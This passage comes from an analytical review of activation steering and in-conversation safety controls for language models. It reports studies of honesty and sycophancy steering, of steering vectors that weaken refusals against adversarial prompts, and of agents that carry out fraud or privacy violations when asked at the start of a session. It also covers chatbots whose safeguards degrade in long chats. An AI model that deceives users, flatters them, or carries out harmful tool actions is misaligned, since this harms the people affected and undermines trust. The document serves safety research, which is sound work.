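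| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, all tokens steered | Honesty, only reply tokens steered | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 24 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | 38 | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 42 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 42 | 78.9% |

With an honest system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty. The third column shows scores on ordinary exam questions, where the steering had nothing to correct. The target method lowered that score by more than 16 points because this model's activations for neutral text lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method treated harmless tokens as dishonest. On Qwen3.6-27B, it lowered the score by only about 0.6 points.

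At the same layer and setting, uniform steering raised honesty by 51 points when it covered both the prompt and the reply, but by 14 when it covered only the reply. The researchers suggest that editing the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. Steering all tokens also means more edits, so starting earlier does not explain the whole gain.

In the multi-turn tests, another copy of the model played the user. All three methods restored honesty over five turns in 20 scenarios, and the text was coherent. They also restored compassion over ten turns in 40 conversations, but replies became less coherent as the conversations went on under uniform steering, though not under the selective methods. In both tests, replies were most repetitive under uniform steering, less so under the target method, and least under the mirror method. In the compassion test, the share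 of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 under uniform steering and stayed stable under the mirror method.

Herbster and colleagues therefore give good evidence that selective steering can preserve text quality in a conversation. They do not isolate the effect of timing, because the methods also differ in the number and size of their edits. Mirroring had the weakest effect on honesty in single replies, so some of its advantage on repetition may come from gentler steering.

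### Scaling the edit instead of switching it

A threshold treats a token just below it very differently from one just above, unless the edit itself is small there. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a weight between 0 and 1:

h′ = (1 − w) h + w × (steered h)

The weight w is a classifier's estimate of how likely the token is to belong to unwanted text. They trained one classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. To compare methods, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%.

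| Model | Toxicity without steering | With a constant vector | With the same vector, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

Scaling helped on all three models. It allows a higher overall strength because most harmless tokens receive little steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that if the classifier learns nothing useful, its estimates stay near 0.5 and the method behaves like constant steering. This fallback does not protect against a classifier that is confidently wrong about a new kind of text.

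### Going back after a late detection

All these loops respond only after a deviation has begun. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this delay lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After every token, the method uses 24 attention heads of Llama 2 7B to estimate the probability that the answer is untruthful. If the probability passes a threshold, the program deletes the last ten tokens and has the model continue from that point with steering until the end of the answer. The score below is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

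| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Steering from the point of detection | 62.1 |
| Deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
| Steering every answer at a fixed strength | 76.1 |
| Going back ten tokens and steering | 80.6 |

Triggered steering without going back was worse than no steering. Going back ten tokens, with the same direction and trigger, raised the score by 18 points. It also deleted the misleading text, so the gain may come partly from the deletion and not only from steering earlier. Rewriting the ten tokens without steering would separate the two effects.

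Matching the strength to the size of the deviation did not help on this measure. A fixed strength after each detection scored 82.1, although varying the strength worked better on multiple-choice questions. Performance fell sharply when Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.6. They suggest that excessive intervention was the cause, but by their definition a higher threshold triggers fewer interventions, so missed cases are the more likely explanation.

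Going back also has practical limits. A developer who shows text to the user as it appears would have to hold back at least ten tokens, and the program cannot take back a reply that the user has already read. An earlier signal would avoid this. One candidate is the user's message, which predicted much of the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis. For truthfulness, though, using only the question to decide when to steer was eight points worse than watching the answer, and slightly worse than steering every answer.

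### Detectors in new conversations

A detector works only if its score measures the same thing when the conversation changes. The honesty boundary on Llama did not meet this condition on ordinary exam questions. The Assistant Axis also predicts harm imperfectly. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Qwen, a model playing an angel was about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and harmful replies was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

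Short coding conversations can also be a misleading guide to long ones. In conversations of up to 15 turns, coding kept models close to the Assistant. But *ContextEcho* documents persona drift in models from several developers during much longer coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. Shortening the history by summarising it did not reliably undo the drift. The study measured behaviour, not activations, so it is unclear whether the axis would have detected the change. A developer who had checked a detector only on short coding chats would have had little reason to expect the problem.

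Herbster and colleagues, however, tested their honesty direction in *Among Us*, a game in which language models playing impostors lie to their crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with mirroring. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the target method raised honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% and mirroring raised it to 75.5%, but uniform steering reached 77.1% without any detector. The direction clearly carried over to the new task, but the benefit of choosing when to use it is much less certain.

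A developer could measure that benefit directly by running conversations in pairs and using steering instead of messages. If one tutor received steering at the points where its partner's detector triggered, and stayed as brief and coherent as the partner, the developer could drop the detector and steer on a schedule.

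## How much the steering direction matters

A developer can test whether a steering vector's direction matters by replacing it with another vector of equal magnitude at the same layer and tokens. Suppose a brevity vector cuts the maths tutor's answers from 200 words to 120. If a random vector of the same magnitude also cuts them to 120, the brevity vector's intended content did not cause the difference. If the random vector leaves the answers at 195 words, the direction accounts for nearly all of the effect.

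Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers, a random vector's cosine with any given direction is typically around 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a random vector has almost no component along the target direction.

On multiple-choice questions, steering vectors pass this test easily. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the relevant answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction. Three kinds of control had average effects near zero:

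- random vectors of the same length
- vectors built from the same examples with randomly swapped labels
- random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount

The last control is useful because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

### A translation task and a grammar task

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether successful steering puts a model into the state it would naturally reach when doing the task.

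They began with a case where an edit clearly changed the model's state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write its position after each one. Part of the position was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they flipped this bit in the activations without changing the text, the model applied the next move to the edited bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind produced this result about 2% of the time. Changing the next move changed the result to match, so the model was computing with the edited value.

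They then tested ordinary steering on two word tasks. Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They computed the steering vector from attention outputs on prompts with correct examples and added it at one layer, at the last token of the shuffled prompt. They then measured how far it moved the model towards the right answer and away from a wrong one, on a scale where 0 means no gain and 1 means the same gain as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at all the remaining layers.

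| Vector added (all of equal length) | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Correct minus shuffled activation, same prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average of that difference over other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Steering vector for a different task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Random vector | −0.316 | 0.175 |

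In Llama, only the vector for the task worked, which is good evidence that its direction mattered. In Qwen, three other vectors did at least as well. Two of them came from the target task, so their success is not very surprising. The third is more surprising because it came from a different task and should not have helped with past tenses. Its size alone cannot explain its success, since the random vector did much worse. Perhaps this vector and the one for the task both made Qwen answer about the word in the question instead of following the shuffled examples.

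The researchers also used different tasks, layers and steering strengths for the two models, choosing settings where steering worked. The table therefore does not show that Qwen models in general are less selective than Llama models.

Qwen's steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts, and Llama's was 26 times as long. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.007 for Qwen and 0.017 for Llama. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect. Steering therefore worked without recreating the model's natural state, at least at that layer and token.

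### Removing the vector at a later layer

The same researchers tested whether the layers above the edit convert the vector into a signal that no longer depends on it. They added the vector at its usual layer, let several layers process the result, and then subtracted the same vector at a higher layer. If the layers in between had already stored the task in another form, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

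In all 14 cases, seven for each model, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the researchers delayed subtraction until blocks 22–24 of Qwen's 28 or blocks 18–25 of Llama's 32. At those depths, comparison vectors also affected the answer, so the researchers found no sign of a separate task state that formed early and sustained itself.

"Later" here means higher in the network. The whole test takes place while the model processes the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything. A test of whether the effect lasts over time would leave the vector in place through every layer at that token, then switch it off for the tokens that follow, as Zhu and Zhu did with Prefix Steering. A vector may have to stay in place through most of the layers to change the first word, and that word can still shape the rest of the reply. The removal test therefore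 doesn't measure whether steering at turn 2 affects turn 10.

### Borrowed vectors for sycophancy

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) reduced sycophancy with persona vectors that were not built for that purpose. They took the vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge from the role library that Lu and colleagues made for the Assistant Axis. For comparison, they built a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

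In each test question, the user stated a philosophical opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which agreed with the user. The sycophancy score is the logarithm of the ratio of the agreeing answer's probability to the other's. A score of 3 means the agreeing answer is about 20 times as likely as the other. Without steering, the average score was 1.01 for Gemma 2 27B and 3.00 for Qwen 3 32B.

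| Change in the sycophancy score | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Random vectors, at the targeted vector's setting | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Three role vectors, average | −0.60 | −1.93 |
| Random vectors, at the role vectors' setting | −0.15 | −0.76 |

The role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen, although their cosines with it were all between −0.17 and 0.17. On Gemma, random vectors had only about a quarter of either effect, so most of the effect depended on direction. On Qwen, random vectors had 39% of the role vectors' effect and 56% of the targeted vector's, and they varied so much that some must have appeared to reduce sycophancy fairly well. A comparison with one random vector, or with one random neuron as in Chawla and Dhiman's experiment, can therefore mislead.

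Qwen's high starting score may explain why random vectors helped. Any disturbance that makes the model less certain will tend to move the score from 3 towards 0, which counts as less sycophancy.

The 98% also depends on the measure. In Qwen's actual choices, the targeted vector reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points, the role vectors by an average of 13.0, and Judge by only 4.4. In Gemma's choices, the role vectors reduced agreement slightly more than the targeted one (9.2 points against 8.9).

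A role's name also did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, whereas on Qwen it was steering away from these roles that reduced it. Kelkar and colleagues excluded both roles from the averages above.

### Why different directions can have the same effect

For a small edit, the effect on a behaviour depends on one component of the vector. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use an approximation that amounts to

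change in behaviour ≈ α × (v · g)

where g is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a cosine of 0.4 with g, and the rest of one is perpendicular to the rest of the other. They have the same effect, but their cosine with each other is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A random vector with a cosine of 0.016 has one twenty-fifth of the effect, and a vector with a cosine of −0.4 has the opposite effect. Direction matters a great deal in this example, but thousands of dimensions leave room for many different vectors that share the useful component.

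Steering in practice is often too strong for this approximation to hold. Two vectors might also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. For example, a Skeptic vector might make the model look for flaws, while a targeted vector might make it give less weight to the user's opinion. A low cosine similarity between the vectors cannot show whether their mechanisms differ, because later layers may still turn both into the same signal.

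To measure how much the steering direction matters, Luo and colleagues tested 960 vectors in Qwen3-14B. They scaled each vector to disturb the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount, then compared its effect with that of a vector built to reduce sycophancy.

| Average cosine with the targeted vector | Effect, relative to the targeted vector |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
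| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Vectors pointing the opposite way reversed the effect, so direction clearly mattered. The exact direction mattered much less, since vectors with a cosine of only 0.30 produced nearly three quarters of the effect. However, the table pools several kinds of vector from one layer of one model, and these kinds may differ in more than their cosine.

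These measurements also show a weakness in controls with swapped labels. A quarter of those vectors had cosines above 0.5 with the targeted vector, so they still contained much of it, while others pointed the opposite way. An average near zero, like the one Raj found for this control, could therefore hide strong effects in opposite directions. When a target vector does no better than such a control, the reason may be that the control contains too much of the target.

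A vector can also have a specific effect and still be mislabeled. In another test, Luo and colleagues steered two models on 64 facts, with a user who was right in one version of each question and wrong in the other. On both measures, steering improved both models' scores when the user was wrong, but in three of these four comparisons it also worsened the score when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the models contradict the user, which would look like error correction in a test where the user was always wrong. Kelkar and colleagues ran a smaller check of this kind on Qwen, which still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims, half true and half false, under the Skeptic and Judge vectors.

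### Harmless traits and weaker refusals

Steering a model towards one trait can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects refusals. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then gave them 100 harmful requests.

On plain requests, the share of unsafe replies typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. With prompts designed to get around refusals, some traits raised the share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

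The direction of a trait's vector predicted these effects much better than the trait's name did. The researchers estimated a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Vectors that pointed against this direction made unsafe replies more common, while vectors that pointed along it made them rarer. For one type of adversarial prompt, the correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the change in unsafe replies was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models. The smallest model showed no such relationship. A vector pointing along the refusal direction also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

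If r is the refusal direction, with length 1, a developer can remove the overlap from a steering vector before using it:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

Although the overlap predicted most of the differences between vectors, removing it reduced the average change in unsafe replies by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

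Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed a learned direction instead. Their method searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests. It also limits how much the intended behaviour may change and penalises extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies across several types of adversarial prompt.

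| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned removal nearly restored Llama's refusals and left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. Li and Kasneci report that steering still largely produced the intended behaviour, and conclude that the harmful component can be separated from the useful one.

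The method is useful, but the results do not quite prove that conclusion, because removing a learned direction from a vector can also add a component that the vector did not have. Suppose a vector has no overlap with refusal, and the learned direction lies between that vector and the opposite of refusal. Removing the learned direction then leaves a vector that pushes towards refusal. This could explain why the Qwen models ended up safer than before.

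### Refusals under random steering

Steering can make a model refuse somewhat less often even when the steering vector doesn't overlap with the refusal direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models with 1,000 random vectors at strengths that lowered their exam scores only slightly. The models refused all 100 harmful requests without steering, but with a random vector, an average of 4.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 3.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's were unsafe.

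Vectors for 1,000 interpretable features, most unrelated to safety, also averaged 4.6% on Llama. Of these, 817 led to an unsafe reply to at least one request, but even the worst did so for only 35 of the 100. Testing a vector on a handful of harmful requests could therefore easily miss the problem. The harmful features had cosines near zero with the refusal direction, so the overlap that Li and colleagues found cannot explain these failures. Both findings can be true if almost any strong vector weakens refusals a little and one that points against refusal weakens them much more.

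The opening of a reply seems especially vulnerable to steering. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes vectors meant to make a model follow instructions or write in JSON. These vectors changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where a refusal normally begins. A developer might therefore protect refusals by starting the same JSON steering a few tokens later. This might not be enough, because some of the replies that Korznikov and colleagues collected opened with a disclaimer and then complied.

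Testing steered models only on ordinary harmful requests can also give false reassurance. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods for making models less likely to refuse harmless requests. The models largely kept refusing plainly harmful requests but became much more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This happened even when the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusals.

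### Content, disturbance or both

Reversing a vector gives another way to separate content from general disturbance. Let E₊ be the change when a developer steers towards a behaviour and E₋ the change when steering away from it. Then

part that depends on direction = (E₊ − E₋) / 2

part common to both directions = (E₊ + E₋) / 2

Raj had models write free answers under both kinds of steering, and another model rated each behaviour from 0 to 4. Applying the formulas to the average ratings gives the last two columns.

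| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards | Depends on direction | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

Sycophancy depended mainly on the steering direction. Hallucination rose equally whichever way the model was steered, which looks like a general disturbance of the model, even though the hallucination vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions. This difference between the two is only rough, because Raj chose the strength separately for each direction, and a score near the end of its scale has more room to move one way than the other.

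A steering result shows that the target vector's specific content matters when the vector clearly outperforms several random vectors and vectors for other behaviours, all of equal size, and when reversing it reverses the effect. Llama's translation vector clearly outperformed both kinds of control, though Shih and colleagues used only one of each. If the controls work as well as the target vector, or if adding and subtracting the vector have the same effect, the result shows general disturbance. If the controls produce a smaller version of the target's effect, as they did for sycophancy in Qwen, content and disturbance probably both contribute. Subtracting the controls' average effect then gives only a rough estimate of the contribution from content, because the two contributions may not simply add together.

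The same controls help interpret timing effects. If a brevity vector shortens the tutor's answers more at turn 2 than at turn 10, and random vectors produce the same gap, the tutor may simply be easier to disturb early in the conversation.

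## Safety controls that run during a conversation

If the maths tutor can also send emails and enter grades, a student might ask it to raise a friend's mark. The tutor should refuse whether this is the student's first request or comes after 20 exercises. In tests of similar tools, however, models have been much more likely to refuse in one case than in the other. The timing and type of safety control a developer needs depend partly on where in a session the model tends to fail.

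### Harmful requests at the start of a session

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested seven open-weight models as agents in 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email service and a healthcare portal. They wrote 400 harmful requests, covering fraud, privacy violations, unauthorised access and manipulation of other people. A request's depth was the number of ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance, that the agent had completed before it. The agent did these tasks with real tool calls, and the full exchange stayed in its history.

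Each harmful request appeared at eight depths from 0 to 20. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the full record and judged whether the agent had carried out or attempted the harmful action. The researchers ran every test with two system prompts. The default described a helpful assistant with tools, and the safety prompt added an instruction to prioritise user safety and politely refuse harmful requests. The table shows the share of safe outcomes.

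| Model | Default prompt, first request | Default prompt, after 20 tasks | Safety prompt, first request | Safety prompt, after 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 57.8% | 14.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 79.1% | 77.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 67.4% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 82.6% |
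| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 94.8% |

With the default prompt, every model was safer after 20 tasks. Much of the change could come from the first task. With the safety prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's safety rose from 14.8% to 80.4% after a single ordinary task. A developer's judgment of this model's safety would therefore depend heavily on whether they tested it in fresh sessions or after a warm-up question.

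The safety prompt that Sun and colleagues tested narrowed the gap between the first request and the last in six of the seven models, and nearly removed it on Qwen3.5-9B. The gap grew only on Llama-3.1-8B. Given these results, and because they tried only one safety prompt, their conclusion that prompt engineering cannot fix this weakness is too strong.

The experiment tested both prompts at every depth, so it can compare the effect of an instruction's content with the effect of a request's position. At the first request, the safety prompt raised the share of safe outcomes by an average of 19 percentage points. Twenty ordinary tasks under the default prompt raised it by 25. Without Llama-3.1-8B, both averages are about 20 points. On that model, the safety prompt's effect also depended on position, adding 9 points at the first request and 30 after 20 tasks. Neither effect therefore clearly outweighs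 the other in this experiment.

### What the earlier tasks contribute

Twenty tasks also add a lot of text to the context, so the gain might come from that text rather than from the depth. To test this, the researchers replaced the earlier requests, the agent's replies, or both. The table shows the share of safe outcomes after 20 rounds with the default prompt.

| Earlier requests and replies | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 4B |
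|---|---|---|---|
| None (first request) | 24% | 53% | 62% |
| Real requests, real replies | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Real requests, random replies | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Random requests, real replies | 26% | 73% | 69% |
| Random requests, random replies | 36% | 77% | 72% |
| Empty requests, empty replies | 57% | 65% | 64% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, replacing the requests with random text removed nearly all of the gain. Qwen3.5-9B did better with 20 rounds of random text than with 20 real tasks. On Qwen3-30B, empty rounds lowered safety from 60% to 50%, while real tasks raised it to 79%. The results therefore depend on the content of the earlier turns as well as their number, and the effect of content differs between models.

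Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more careful. They found that a simple boundary in the activations at the start of the reply separated safe from unsafe outcomes with over 90% accuracy, and that the same requests moved to the safe side as depth increased. This shows that the change is already present when the agent begins to answer, but something other than a persona could produce much the same result.

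Some of the highest safety scores seem to come from agents that stop calling tools and so can do no harm. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with lines like "Sure, I can help", Llama-3.1-8B reached a safety score of 92%, but its accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 78% to 50%. The agent had apparently learned from its history to answer in words instead of calling tools. After real tasks, the same model's API-Bank score rose from 79% to 87%, so inactivity does not explain the 52-point safety gain in that condition.

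On the strength of this, Sun and colleagues recommend a warm-up of five to ten ordinary tasks before an agent meets its users. Twenty such tasks also raised safety on two outside tests, by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent Safety Bench. The alternatives had larger costs:

- Example refusals in the history brought safety to 90–99% on the researchers' own test, but lowered Qwen3-30B from 63% to 22% on AgentHarm. After 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from none.
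- Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on safety examples cut its accuracy on multi-step tool tasks from 64% to 17%.

The warm-up also takes up context in every session, and Qwen3-30B lost a few points on both tests of ordinary tool use. Still, it is easy to try, and it would most help the models that perform worst without it.

### Safeguards in long chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the opposite problem, stating that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, when a user mentions suicide, ChatGPT may point to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI published no failure rates by conversation length, though it can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher.

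Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, similarly said that chatbots in general can have difficulty recognising when they have become absurd in long conversations and correcting course, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). The case discussed was that of Allan Brooks, who spent three weeks talking with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a formula on which the world's future depended.

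Both patterns can be real. Sun and colleagues' agents completed unrelated chores before receiving an openly harmful request. In a conversation like Brooks's, the danger builds up in the history itself, as each agreeable reply becomes an example for the next. Lu and colleagues saw a similar split in models' activations, which stayed near the default persona during coding and moved away from it during therapy-like talk. Sun and colleagues also stopped at 20 tasks, a much shorter history than Brooks's three weeks. The number of turns is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what they contained.

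OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fall short of the company's standards. The reduction is relative to the earlier failure rate, so if 10% of replies had been bad before, 2% to 3.5% would be bad afterwards. heise online's *ChatGPT* instead took the figure to mean that more than 20% of replies still fall short. The same article gives a reliability of 95% for the new models in longer conversations. If that applies to each reply, a conversation with 50 sensitive replies would still contain an average of 2.5 failures.

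A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), addresses risk that becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs to interpret later requests. To carry these signs between conversations, a separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT receives only when they are relevant to a serious concern and that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

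These results are encouraging but hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests were also OpenAI's own simulations of difficult cases. The company checked for drawbacks too, and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which matters because an error in a summary can carry over into a user's new chat.

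### How deeply a safety prompt changes the model

If safety weakens somewhere in a session, an obvious response is a firmer safety instruction. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, report that such instructions barely change what happens inside a model. They gave 17 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 20 system prompts of five kinds and the same 100 questions. Then they compared the activations at each layer with and without the system prompt, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

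CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the centred activations for the same tokens under the two conditions, one row per token, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix. The result is 1 if the tokens relate to each other in the same way in both conditions, and lower if the pattern has changed. The researchers counted a layer as changed when its average CKA fell below 0.95. These are the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

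| Kind of system prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3% |
| Format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

Safety prompts did not differ significantly from minimal ones in the share of layers they changed. Prompt length cannot explain why persona prompts changed more, because safety prompts averaged 15 tokens and persona prompts 14. Persona prompts also changed more layers in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, they changed 81.5% of layers, while safety prompts changed 9.1%. Among the persona prompts, the Shakespearean actor prompt changed more layers (61.2%) than the kindergarten teacher prompt (36.2%), so a persona seems to change more layers the further it is from the model's normal manner.

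All these instructions were in the same place, so the differences come from their content. The differences may not reveal a weakness in safety prompts, because the questions covered things like factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. "Answer as a Shakespearean actor" changes the reply to every such question, whereas an instruction to refuse harmful requests should leave most replies unchanged. A safety prompt that changed half the layers on a question about geography would probably be a bad one.

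Usama and Chang also found that restrictive prompts and permissive ones ("you have no restrictions") produced almost the same profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.997, and concluded that the two use nearly identical pathways. CKA cannot support that conclusion because, as they prove, the first-order effects of a small change cancel out, so the score depends on the square of the change. Two prompts that push the activations equally far in opposite directions would therefore get about the same score.

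They did check that the changed layers affect behaviour. Restoring the original activations in those layers altered the output more than restoring them in unaffected layers, in 16 of 17 models. But the check used ten coding questions and counted lines that looked like code, so it provides little evidence about refusals. Sun and colleagues' safety prompt raised safety at the first request by 7 to 37 points, depending on the model, so a safety instruction can clearly matter when there is something to refuse. The layer measurements still need to be repeated on harmful requests, at several depths.

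### Controls in deployed chatbots

Companies already intervene during conversations, with some measures aimed at the user and others at the model. The difference matters because a notice on the user's screen doesn't have to enter the model's context.

| Measure | Who or what receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's suggestion to take a break | The user | In very long sessions |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | The user | At intervals set by law |
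| Claude's long-conversation reminder | The model | In long conversations |
| ChatGPT's safety summary | The model | When earlier warning signs become relevant |
| ChatGPT's safety routing | A different model takes over | When a message is sensitive |

Anthropic describes the long-conversation reminder in system prompts it has published for Claude. According to these prompts, Claude may forget its instructions in a long conversation, and Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude should follow them if relevant and otherwise continue as normal. The reminder therefore appears as late in the context as possible, like the tutor's reminder before turn 10. Some users complained in 2025 that Claude turned cold partway through ordinary projects or began to question their mental health. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test that weighs the reminder's benefits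 against such false alarms, or that compares the reminder with a neutral message at the same point.

Safety routing can change which model responds to a user. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system may switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touches on sensitive and emotional topics. Routing happens separately for each message, and any switch is temporary. Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following. A user who has talked to one model for weeks is likely to notice a different one, even if its answer is safer.

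The switch ends after the message, but the careful reply stays in the history that the original model receives. That could make its next answer safer, just as one short answer from the tutor makes another more likely. It could also have little effect if the rest of the history makes a less safe answer more likely. OpenAI's statement gives no figures for the replies after a switch.

A product can also suggest starting a new chat. This removes a history that has gone wrong, but it would also remove the warning signs that OpenAI's summaries are supposed to preserve, and for an agent it would bring back the risky first request. Adding a warm-up or a safety summary to the new chat might avoid some of these problems, though nobody seems to have tested this.

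### Reminders that the law requires

New York and California require some reminders to users. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. At the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The opening notice is required no more than once a day.

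California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, uses the same interval but applies it only to users whom the operator of a companion chatbot knows to be minors. The operator must remind these users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For other users, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Neither provision requires the operator to remind the model of anything.

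The three-hour interval between notices does not seem to be based on an experiment. A study would have to assign users to different intervals and measure the effects. Research on reminders to models cannot replace such a study, because a person who reads "you are talking to an AI" may forget it, resent it or stop noticing it, and these reactions have little to do with attention weights. Many conversations also end before the second notice is due. At one exchange a minute, three hours is 180 exchanges, more than in almost any of the drift experiments.

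The content of the notice deserves as much attention as the interval. Brooks was mistaken about a formula, but nothing suggests he thought ChatGPT was a person. He would have learned nothing new from a reminder that it was an AI, whether it appeared every three hours or every ten minutes. A suggestion to take a break or ask someone else about the formula might have helped him more. For a lonely teenager who has begun to treat a companion chatbot as a friend, the reminder could be more relevant, or it could be painful to read. Only a trial with real users could show which.

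### Predicting when a chatbot will turn harmful

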